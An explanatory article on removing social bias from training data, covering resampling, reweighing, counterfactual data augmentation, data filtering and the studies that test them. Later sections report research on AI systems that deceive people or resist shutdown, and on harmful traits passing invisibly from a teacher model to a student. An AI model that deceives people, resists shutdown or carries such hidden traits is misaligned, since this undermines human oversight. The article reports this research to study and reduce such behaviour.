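Suppose a company trains a model on 100 past job applications. Sixty came from men, of whom 30 were hired, and 40 came from women, of whom 10 were hired. The hiring rate was 50% for men and 25% for women, so the model could learn to prefer men.

Resampling changes which records the model sees. The company could undersample by dropping 20 of the hired men, which leaves 10 hired and 30 rejected applicants of each sex. Or it could oversample by including each hired woman three times, which gives 30 hired and 30 rejected of each sex. Both datasets are balanced, but the hiring rate is 25% in the smaller one and 50% in the larger. Undersampling also throws away information, while oversampling makes the model depend heavily on whatever the ten hired women happened to have in common.

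Reweighing keeps every record and changes how much it counts in the training loss. Each record gets the weight

$$w=\frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group},\text{label})}$$

A record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually have it. For hired men, the expected share is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ and the actual share is 0.30, so the weight is $0.24/0.30=0.8$.

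| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hired men | 30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Rejected men | 30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| Hired women | 10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 24 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 24 out of 60 for men and 16 out of 40 for women. Both are 40%, the same as the company's overall rate.

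The formula's built-in target is equal hiring rates. If the men in this pool really were better qualified, the weights would hide that.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) uses software to find sentences containing words that name a group and add a copy of each with those words swapped. For example, "He is a software developer" is copied as "She is a software developer". If 90 sentences about engineers use "he" and 10 use "she", adding the swapped copies gives 100 sentences with each pronoun. A one-sided version replaces sentences about the more common group with their swapped versions, so the corpus doesn't grow.

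Swapping gendered words takes some care because "her" has to become "his" in one sentence and "him" in another. Swaps can also make true sentences false. For example, an article about Henry VIII would now describe a queen of England who had six husbands.

The version that keeps both copies also assumes a target, namely equal shares in every context, even for dental assistants.

### Why web text is harder

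Reweighing needs a group and a label for every record, and web pages come with neither. In pretraining, the "label" is the next word, so the developer would face a separate version of the hiring problem for every context in which a word can appear. The developer would also have to infer the groups with word lists or classifiers, which make mistakes. And because a page can cover several subjects, giving extra weight to an article that quotes a female engineer also gives extra weight to any passage in it about old people.

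This gets worse as the number of attributes grows. Ten attributes with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have over a million. Many combinations would not occur in any document, so there would be no documents to reweight for them.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is easier to apply to text than rebalancing, since it needs no labels and edits one sentence at a time. But it needs a word list for each attribute, and it can only swap groups that the text names.

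### The Fraunhofer pipeline

Görge and colleagues, most of whom work at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, built a system that corrects a text collection and then tested whether models trained on the result were less biased. They used Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles that resembles the training data of a language model. The system has four components:

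1. **Word lists.** GPT-4.1 proposes words that name a group, and a person removes the unsuitable ones. The pair "manager" and "manageress" had to go, because a manager can be a woman. The final gender list has 142 pairs.
2. **Measurement.** Software counts the words for each group and compares the shares with an equal split. The score is half the sum of the differences. Small Heap had 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, or 71.6% and 28.4%. Each share is 21.6 points from 50%, so the score is 0.216.
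3. **Stereotype detection.** A small language model flags possible stereotypes. A larger one identifies features such as how sweeping the generalization is, and a formula turns these into a strength score. The system deletes the strongest stereotypes, which for gender meant 13,452 of about 510,000 sentences with gendered words. It still flags many harmless sentences.
4. **CDA.** The researchers compared two one-sided versions. The basic version swaps words in half of the eligible sentences. The checked version skips sentences that seem political or historical, makes only as many swaps as it needs to balance the groups, and uses a language model to pick most of the replacement words and check the new sentence.

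The table shows the effect on the data. A score of zero means the groups have equal shares. Scores can't be compared across attributes because the maximum depends on the number of groups. One person judged 100 sentences per method and counted leaving a sentence unchanged as correct if a swap would have spoiled it.

| Attribute | Original score | Score after basic CDA | Score after checked CDA | Correct decisions, basic | Correct decisions, checked |
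| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

For gender, the checked version was better in both respects. For age and religion, it changed only about 1,300 and 1,200 sentences respectively, so the imbalance stayed almost the same. The basic version appeared to balance age well, but more than three quarters of its decisions were wrong. Görge and colleagues explain that writers routinely use "he" and "she" when gender isn't the point, but rarely mention a religion unless it matters to the sentence.

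The basic version also overshot, which its gender score does not show. Equalizing the counts required changing about 178,000 words from male to female, and the basic version changed male words in about 190,000 sentences. Its score of 0.121 must therefore mean that about 62% of the gendered words were now female.

### How much of the gain came from the correction

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights (Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B) on the gender-corrected data, which means they continued training the existing models on this smaller dataset. They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of uncorrected text from the same source. The table shows the results for the largest model.

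| Test | Best score | Before fine-tuning | Uncorrected data | Basic CDA | Checked CDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedditBias | 0 | -4.75 | -1.16 | -1.41 | -1.55 |
| BBQ, ambiguous gender questions | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| HONEST (toxic completions) | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, not bias) | 100% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

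The two corrected models scored better than the original on all four bias tests, but training on uncorrected data also improved all four scores, and by more on three of them. Corrected data did better only on HONEST, by a margin small enough to be chance. Comparing the corrected models only with the original would therefore overstate the benefit of the correction. The results for the smaller models were similarly mixed, and Qwen's CrowS-Pairs score got worse with corrected data.

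Many earlier studies of debiased data compared only the original model with one fine-tuned on corrected data, so some of the improvements they reported may have come from fine-tuning itself. Görge and colleagues recommend always testing a third version as well, fine-tuned on the original data. This version also helps explain any loss of accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy fell by about six points after fine-tuning on the corrected data. Without the third version, we might have blamed the correction, but accuracy fell slightly more after fine-tuning on the uncorrected data.

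### Why some answers overshot

The researchers also wrote a simpler test, in which the models completed sentences about occupations, such as "The nurse is a". Ten of the occupations were stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male. The table gives the female share of the gendered words in the completions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Occupations | Before fine-tuning | Uncorrected data | Basic CDA | Checked CDA |
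| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Stereotypically female | 78% | 85% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Stereotypically male | 36% | 29% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Stereotypically female | 73% | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Stereotypically male | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stereotypically female | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stereotypically male | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |

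With checked CDA, the two Llama models came close to an even split between men and women for stereotypically male jobs, which they did not do with uncorrected data. But all three models became more likely to describe people in stereotypically female jobs as women, who were already the majority there.

One-sided CDA would produce this pattern. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about engineers, 90 with "he" and 10 with "she", and 100 about nurses, 10 with "he" and 90 with "she". If a developer changes "he" to "she" in half of the "he" sentences in each group and leaves the "she" sentences alone, the female share rises from 10% to 55% for engineers and from 90% to 95% for nurses.

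In this example, the difference between the two occupations also shrinks, from 80 points to 40. It shrank in the models too. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between stereotypically female and male jobs was about 50 points before fine-tuning, 40 after fine-tuning on uncorrected data, and 21 and 27 after fine-tuning on the corrected versions. In Qwen, part of the narrowing was inevitable, because a share of 98% has almost no room to rise. The correction therefore weakened the link between gender and occupation, but it also pushed all the answers toward women. Swapping in both directions within each occupation should avoid this overshoot, but the experiment didn't test that.

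### Balanced data and amplified bias

A model can also be biased when the developer has balanced every label correctly. In the best-known demonstration, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, 2018) started with imSitu, a set of pictures labelled with activities such as cooking. They removed pictures until every activity had as many men as women, then trained a model to recognize the activity.

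To measure how much gender information was left, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a picture showed a man or a woman without using the picture itself. For the balanced pictures, a classifier given only the correct activity labels was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while one given the model's outputs was right 75% of the time. For the original, unbalanced pictures, the figures were 68% and 77%. Balancing had removed most of the gender information from the labels but hardly any from the model's outputs. After adjusting for the model's accuracy, the researchers put the amplification at 21.6 points with balancing and 20.5 without it. They found much the same in COCO, a set of pictures labelled with objects.

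The size of these gaps is a little uncertain because the classifiers received yes-or-no labels in one case and the model's numerical scores in the other, and numerical scores can carry more information. This doesn't affect the comparison between balanced and unbalanced training, where the classifiers could predict gender from the model's outputs almost equally well.

Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled cues act as proxies for gender. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. The model learns that children are a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across all the pictures, the model will wrongly label more women than men as cooking. The dataset's creators could not have balanced how often children appear with each gender, because the children were not labelled.

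The hiring example has the same problem. Reweighing makes the overall hiring rates equal for men and women, but the model can still learn from any mention of sports teams or career breaks in the applications.

### Better-chosen balancing

Agarwal, Muku and colleagues (2021), in *Does Data Repair Lead to Fair Models?*, attributed the problem to what Wang and colleagues had balanced, rather than to balancing itself. A dataset with 1,000 men and 1,000 women next to chairs, and ten of each next to snowboards, passes the earlier test but still shows both in a narrow range of settings. Agarwal and colleagues also wanted each gender to appear about as often with one object as with another.

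They measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the counts divided by their mean:

$$c_v=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

If men appear with three objects 90, 60 and 30 times, the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is about 24.5, so $c_v$, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.41. If they appear 60 times with each, $c_v$ is zero. The method, called data repair, builds a training set by repeatedly adding whichever picture keeps $c_v$ lowest. On COCO, $c_v$ for men was 1.12 in the earlier balanced set and 0.23 in the repaired one.

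With the same type of network, amplification fell from 10.4 points to 2.3, and precision rose slightly. Amplification also fell by 44 to 64% in three other networks. Wang and colleagues had reduced it to 2.5 points by combining their balanced data with a training penalty that applied when the model's internal signals revealed gender, but this had lowered precision.

Data repair still depends on labels. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) looked at combinations of labels. In imSitu, pictures of someone unloading something and pictures taken indoors both show mostly men, but pictures of someone unloading something indoors show mostly women, often with laundry or dishes. A dataset that is balanced for each label can still be skewed for a pair of labels. Balancing every combination isn't realistic, since the 52 objects they used from COCO have more than four quadrillion possible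 combinations.

When Zhao and colleagues retested data repair with combinations included, the amplification score rose from 14.5 to 17.2 on COCO but fell from 37.5 to 16.2 on imSitu. Precision fell by about five points on both, probably because the method uses fewer pictures. They conclude that the results show the "futility of balancing datasets", which seems too strong when one of the two scores fell by more than half. Their score also counts every departure from the training data, including cases where the model weakens a skew. In a related experiment with balanced COCO data, the average change was negative, so the model had mostly weakened or reversed skews. The higher score on COCO may therefore not mean more stereotyping.

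### Tests on image-text models

These experiments used models that choose from a fixed list of labels. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test on models that match pictures to any text. In *CLIP the Bias*, they trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, most of them on a billion image-text pairs. They selected data so that men and women appeared equally often and gender was uncorrelated with occupation.

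Balancing the data weakened the models' general tendency to match unrelated pictures to "man" more than to "woman", and it weakened their associations between occupations and gender. Training longer on the original data did not reduce the general preference for "man", and it strengthened the occupational associations.

CLIP might also link pilots to men indirectly, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. The researchers therefore had a language model suggest related concepts, such as "computer" and "briefcase", and removed their correlation with gender too. This further reduced the general preference for "man" but left the occupational associations worse than they were after balancing without the extra concepts. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the added requirements conflicted with the original ones, since no selection of the data could satisfy all of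 them. If so, adding more attributes will eventually undo some of the progress on the first few.

Balancing tended to improve image classification but make it harder to find the right caption for a picture. With better data filtering and a newer design, balancing no longer made captions harder to find. The correct caption was among the top five for 87% of pictures, compared with 86% without balancing. The loss of quality is therefore avoidable, at least for this kind of model. But the researchers still think balancing is not enough to make systems built on CLIP behave fairly.

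### Whether an early correction survives fine-tuning

Most companies start from a model that someone else pretrained, so a correction made in pretraining helps them only if it survives their own fine-tuning.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested something close to this by switching datasets partway through training. The model's general preference for "man" or "woman" depended mostly on the data it saw last, even when that was only the final 10%. Associations with occupations changed gradually and depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether it came first or last. If language models behave the same way, ordinary fine-tuning would quickly undo a correction to how often women appear, but would leave much of a correction to stereotypes in place. In that case, a developer with a biased model could also correct how often women appear with a little balanced data at the end of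 training, but would need much more to correct the stereotypes.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that early corrections for bias in a language model can survive later fine-tuning. They studied RoBERTa, a small model from before the chatbot era, and problems such as hate-speech detectors that flag "I am a Muslim". They first trained the model on one dataset while penalizing it for relying on words that name groups, then fine-tuned it on another without the penalty.

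They made the comparison that Görge and colleagues later called for. One score adds up how far each group word's false-alarm rate differs from the overall rate. When both datasets came from the same collection of posts, the score was 21.5 without early training, 17.7 with early training but no penalty, and 10.0 with the penalty, so most of the gain came from the penalty. When the early training used posts from a different forum, the scores were 20.0, 14.0 and 12.2. Most of that gain came from the early training itself, and the difference between 14.0 and 12.2 is within the margin of error. Applying the penalty during the final fine-tuning worked much better in both cases, with scores of 4.8 and 4.2.

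Some corrections didn't help. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the model with the early correction was more biased than one with no early training. Jin and colleagues corrected the model through a training penalty rather than by editing its data, so their results don't show how long the effect of edited data would last.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that working on the fine-tuning data was more promising. But simple changes to how often words occur together in that data had no effect once a model had been pretrained.

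Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments and found a likely reason. They fine-tuned BERT, another small model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies, and measured how much more often it was right for one gender. The share of women in each occupation's biographies explained more of this bias than the pretrained model's own associations did. Yet resampling the biographies to even out that share made no difference, even with the pronouns already removed. When the researchers then deleted the 75 most relevant words with vectors close to "he" or "she", the bias fell for every occupation. As with the children in the kitchen, the model had been relying on cues that balancing the groups left in place.

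Baksi and colleagues also varied the pretrained model by adding random noise to its weights, and found no effect. Noise isn't a correction, so this result is weak evidence about what balanced pretraining data would do.

Görge and colleagues' more recent experiment, which used larger models, shows that fine-tuning can shift the answers a lot, but not necessarily toward the target. They point out that their fine-tuning data, about 19 million tokens, was tiny compared with the pretraining data, and that leaving stereotypes out of a small dataset doesn't remove the ones a model has already learned. They recommend correcting the pretraining data where possible and continuing to make corrections at every later stage.

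In a second task, Baksi and colleagues trained BERT to detect toxic comments, and it classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. When they removed every comment that mentioned such identity terms from the fine-tuning data, a model without pretraining lost the bias, but the pretrained one kept it. During pretraining, it had probably learned from web text that people often use the word as an insult.

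## Filtering the training data

A developer can delete text from the training data instead of rebalancing or rewriting it. Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that most leading AI companies already filter their pretraining data as part of their safety work. A filter can reduce an inherited bias by removing text that expresses it, but it can also create a bias if it wrongly removes more of one group's writing than another's.

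### How a filter works

The simplest filter is a word list. Software deletes every document that contains a listed word, whatever the context. A classifier takes more work to build. People label some documents as harmful or harmless, and a small model learns from these examples to score any document from 0 to 1. The developer picks a threshold, and software deletes everything that scores above it.

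Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, of which 500 are harmful. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Share of removals that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 200 | 300 | 50 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 475 | 25 | 1,900 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 75 more harmful documents but deletes 1,500 more harmless ones. Harmless documents are so much more common that even a small error rate among them removes a lot of text.

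The filter may also make more errors on some kinds of text than on others. Suppose 300 of the 9,500 harmless documents are in a minority dialect that the labellers tended to mistake for rudeness. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter might remove 90 of these 300 documents and 310 of the other 9,200. It would then wrongly delete 30% of the harmless documents in the dialect and about 3% of the rest, a difference that the overall error rate of 4% would hide.

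Developers can combine word lists with classifiers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this to filter out biology that might help someone make a weapon. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two terms from the list and were kept without further checks. A classifier could then review the rest. In the data for the last part of pretraining, the word list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 5.0%. This design suits technical subjects, which have their own vocabulary. It would work badly for stereotypes, because a sentence calling Italians lazy contains no unusual words and would never reach the classifier.

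Deleting whole documents also discards useful text when the unwanted part is short. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving related biology. They compared a filter that deleted documents with one that acted on individual tokens, and the token filter removed as much medical knowledge while preserving more biology. In their largest models, which had 1.8 billion weights, filtering documents left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. With token filtering, the fraction was less than a seven-thousandth. A stereotype often takes up one sentence of a long article, so finer filtering might also help remove stereotypes if a classifier can recognize them.

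### Whose text the filters removed

The best-documented case is C4, the collection of web pages used in one of the retrieval experiments. Its makers deleted every page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), Dodge and colleagues examined C4 in 2021 and found that such lists suppress non-pornographic text by queer people and sex educators, along with harmless mentions of identities and body parts. Xu and colleagues showed, also in 2021, that filtering on similar words can make a model work worse for the community concerned.

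Dodge and colleagues also found that the list removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted the documents in C4 with and without the word list in *Data Caricatures*. The list reduced the whole collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but reduced the documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

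That classifier is unreliable. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of the language in 23% to 45% of the texts, depending on the classifier's confidence, with the lowest share where its confidence was highest. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so the 37% partly reflects the loss of pages about rap music. But separate software that detects grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", showed that the word list had made all of these features rarer.

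The list also missed much of what a bias filter would need to catch. The native speakers judged that about a quarter of the African American Language texts left in C4 reinforced stereotypes. This figure is rough because they rarely agreed on which ones did, but some of these texts plainly contained listed words with an asterisk or a changed spelling.

Newer filters use models instead of word lists, and many still have the problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, including filters for language, toxicity and general quality. Thirteen gave lower average scores to web text classified as African American Language than to text classified as mainstream white English. This comparison uses the same unreliable classifier, and average scores don't show how many documents a developer would lose at a particular threshold.

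In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), every word-list and classifier method for removing harmful text deleted mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues compared four filters on sentences from the web and traced much of the difference to C4's word list. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the list flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. The figures were 77% for transgender people and 48% for people who are not transgender. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about people who are not transgender (5.7%). These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they are better evidence of which filter is responsible than of how much text each group loses.

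Stranisci and colleagues also asked two students which sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The filters' true error rate is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on.

### What 25 data recipes did to bias

These studies examined the data, not the models trained on it. Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models of about a billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The models differed only in the sources of their training data and how strictly a filter had selected the documents.

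The researchers used CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet, which also has a neutral score of 50%. Dolma and DCLM in the table are large open collections of mostly web text.

| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| 75% Dolma, 25% DCLM | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% Dolma, 50% DCLM | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 25% Dolma, 75% DCLM | 58.6% | 63.5% |
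| DCLM | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM, top 10% by a general quality filter | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM, top 10% by an educational filter | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| DCLM, top 3% by an educational filter | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Removing Reddit, an obvious candidate for removal, from Dolma barely changed the overall scores but did change the scores for individual types of bias. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, while race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests. Every time the researchers removed a source from Dolma, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance rose on CrowS-Pairs and the score for religion rose on StereoSet. A developer who removed Reddit to reduce gender bias could therefore make another bias worse, and might not notice if they used only one of the tests.

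Mixing the two collections had no consistent effect on the StereoSet score, which was highest for a mixture. The CrowS-Pairs score rose with the share of DCLM, but only by three points in total. General quality filtering also had inconsistent effects. Keeping the top 10% of documents lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 1.9 points for DCLM and raised it by 3.7 points for another collection.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. The margin of error is a little over two points on each test. There was also only one model per recipe, and changing the random seed alone can move a CrowS-Pairs score by almost four points.

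The educational filter is the most likely exception. It favors pages that resemble teaching material, and the stricter version lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by seven points, well beyond the margin of error. StereoSet scores fell too, but by less. However, the seven-point drop was the largest among 25 recipes, which makes it more likely to be a lucky result, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection that other developers built with a similar filter, had an unremarkable score of 57.2%. FineWeb-Edu also had the smallest share of African American Language of any collection Deas and colleagues examined, about one document in 110,000. A strict filter could therefore improve a stereotype score while removing nearly all of a group's own writing.

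### When toxic text made a model easier to correct

Filtering assumes that a model trained on less harmful text will be easier to make harmless. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case where the opposite was true. They trained copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for extreme and abusive content. They varied the 4chan share from zero to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models at each level.

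They then tried three ways of making the models less toxic: an instruction in the prompt, post-training on preferences, and activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals away from toxicity while it writes. Software scored the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 100. The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and models trained on data with 10%, using prompts that mostly concern minorities and other demographic groups. A rise in the loss, measured on ordinary web text, means the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

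| Correction | Toxicity without 4chan | Toxicity with 10% 4chan | Loss without 4chan | Loss with 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

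The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it before any correction, but less toxic after each correction. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, steering became less effective again, though it still worked better than on the model trained without 4chan.

Li and colleagues think the reason lies in how models store concepts. A model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so their directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

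$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is 2 units. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern was highly entangled, but much less so after the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen very little of it lacks a direction for toxicity that can be steered without much effect on other features. Consistent with this, simple classifiers using OLMo-1B's internal signals recognized toxic text slightly better when the model's training data had included 4chan.

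Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model trained with 4chan data and by 0.28 in the other. This doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because suppressing a less entangled concept should raise the loss less. But the same setting may push the two models by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare them at a similar loss. Medium steering reduced toxicity to 8.2 in the model trained with 4chan data, at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering reduced it only to 19.8 in the other, at a loss of 2.88. Training with 4chan data therefore still has an advantage, at least in models this small.

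The practical advice is less clear. The experiment added an extreme source to a collection that was already filtered, which is different from leaving an ordinary web collection unfiltered. The benefit also depends on applying the correction, and anyone who runs the downloaded model without one gets the more toxic version. Toxicity is also only loosely related to most inherited bias, since a polite story in which every engineer is a man would score close to zero for toxicity.

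### Knowledge and attitudes

O'Brien and colleagues got a much more favorable result from filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with text about dangerous biology and some with it filtered out. The models trained on filtered data did far worse than the others on questions about that subject and about as well on unrelated questions.

The effect also lasted. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens about the subject, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards came from post-training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training safeguards but didn't affect the filtered models. This durability matters to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, and many corrections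 for bias have lacked it.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can keep a model from acquiring knowledge but not what they call propensities, such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests. In their explanation, precise technical facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't work the facts out. A model can pick up a propensity from almost anywhere because it doesn't require precise information. This would reconcile their findings with those of Li and colleagues.

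Rathi and Radford's results offer some support. Earlier research had found that models trained on less toxic text are harder to teach to respond properly to toxic requests. Rathi and Radford found the reverse for medical knowledge, where models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on unfiltered data. But nobody in these studies filtered knowledge and an attitude from the same corpus, with equally accurate filters, and compared the results. The toxicity experiments also used smaller models and measured something different, how well a later correction works. These differences in method could explain some of the apparent difference between knowledge and attitudes.

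If the suggestion is right, most stereotypes should be hard to filter out. The link between "Italy" and "lazy" depends on how often words occur together across a corpus, and deleting the most blatant sentences leaves many weaker ones. The same applies to the link between engineers and "he", which comes almost entirely from sentences that nobody would call harmful. Some political slants may be easier to remove. A government's official account of one event is fairly specific and may use distinctive phrases that software can find, even when other websites have copied it. A generally favorable view of that government would probably be harder to remove. Researchers could test this by running the state-media experiment in reverse, removing the official text from the training data.

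Even successful filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it retrieves. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well.

### Adding good examples

A developer can also leave the bad text in place and add better text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for a different problem. They suspected that models learn how an AI should behave partly from stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model and gave each one thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended.

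For the filtered version, the researchers used a word list to remove about 9% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI. Two other versions were trained on all the original data plus documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the training text. These documents showed AI systems making either the good or the bad choice in situations like those in the test. To check that the models weren't just memorizing answers, the researchers created no documents for one set of questions.

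| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding examples of AI behaving well helped far more, and doing both was about as effective as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The good examples often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it, so they taught the model what to do. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Adding the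 examples only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Average performance on general tests fell by two to four percentage points.

After post-training, the model trained on extra bad examples was also less misaligned than the one trained on unfiltered data. Like the 4chan result, this suggests that exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to correct later.

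The experiment is at most suggestive for social bias. It measured what a model does when told that it is an AI assistant, and the added documents were about AI assistants. There is no equally direct way to tell a model which documents describe how it should write about nurses. The amount of relevant text also differs. Examples that make up 1% of the data can outweigh web text about AI in rare dilemmas, but men and women appear in nearly every kind of text. In the 50-million-token collection that Görge and colleagues corrected, gendered words alone made up about one token in 60.

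The target is also different, because in the AI scenarios one option is right and the ideal score is zero. If the target for engineers is an even split, adding stories about female engineers helps only up to a point, and adding too many would produce the same overshoot as one-sided counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). A useful test would train one model on data with added documents in which people judge members of different groups fairly, train another on a copy of the data with stereotyped documents removed, and measure both models' decisions and word associations.

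### Traits that leave no visible trace

Every filter described so far depends on something in the text that a person or a classifier could recognize. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that contains no recognizable sign of it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a student, another copy of the same model, on those numbers. The student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

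Gisler and colleagues ran their test on ordinary language. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes, then discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal. A student trained on paraphrases from a teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when every sentence the teacher paraphrased was an insult to dolphins. Of the five animals tested, two showed a strong effect, two showed a weak one, and owls showed no clear effect.

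Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, offer an explanation. A list of numbers can be continued in many acceptable ways, and a teacher's preference makes some of them slightly more likely. A student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate those choices by moving a little toward the teacher's preference. One example has almost no effect, but thousands of them push the student in the same direction. The researchers found that how strongly an example reflected the preference was only weakly correlated (0.05 to 0.27) with the change it caused in a single training step. Over 200 steps, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85, though these compared averages of groups of examples, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

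If this explanation is right, the trait should also pass less easily to a student with different weights. Liu and colleagues did find much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same one. They cite one report of transfer between model families, in records of AI agents' actions, so a shared origin may not be necessary. Most of the evidence concerns teachers and students of the same origin, and the traits were mainly favorite animals and general misbehaviour. Whether a stereotype about nurses or a political slant can spread this way is unknown.

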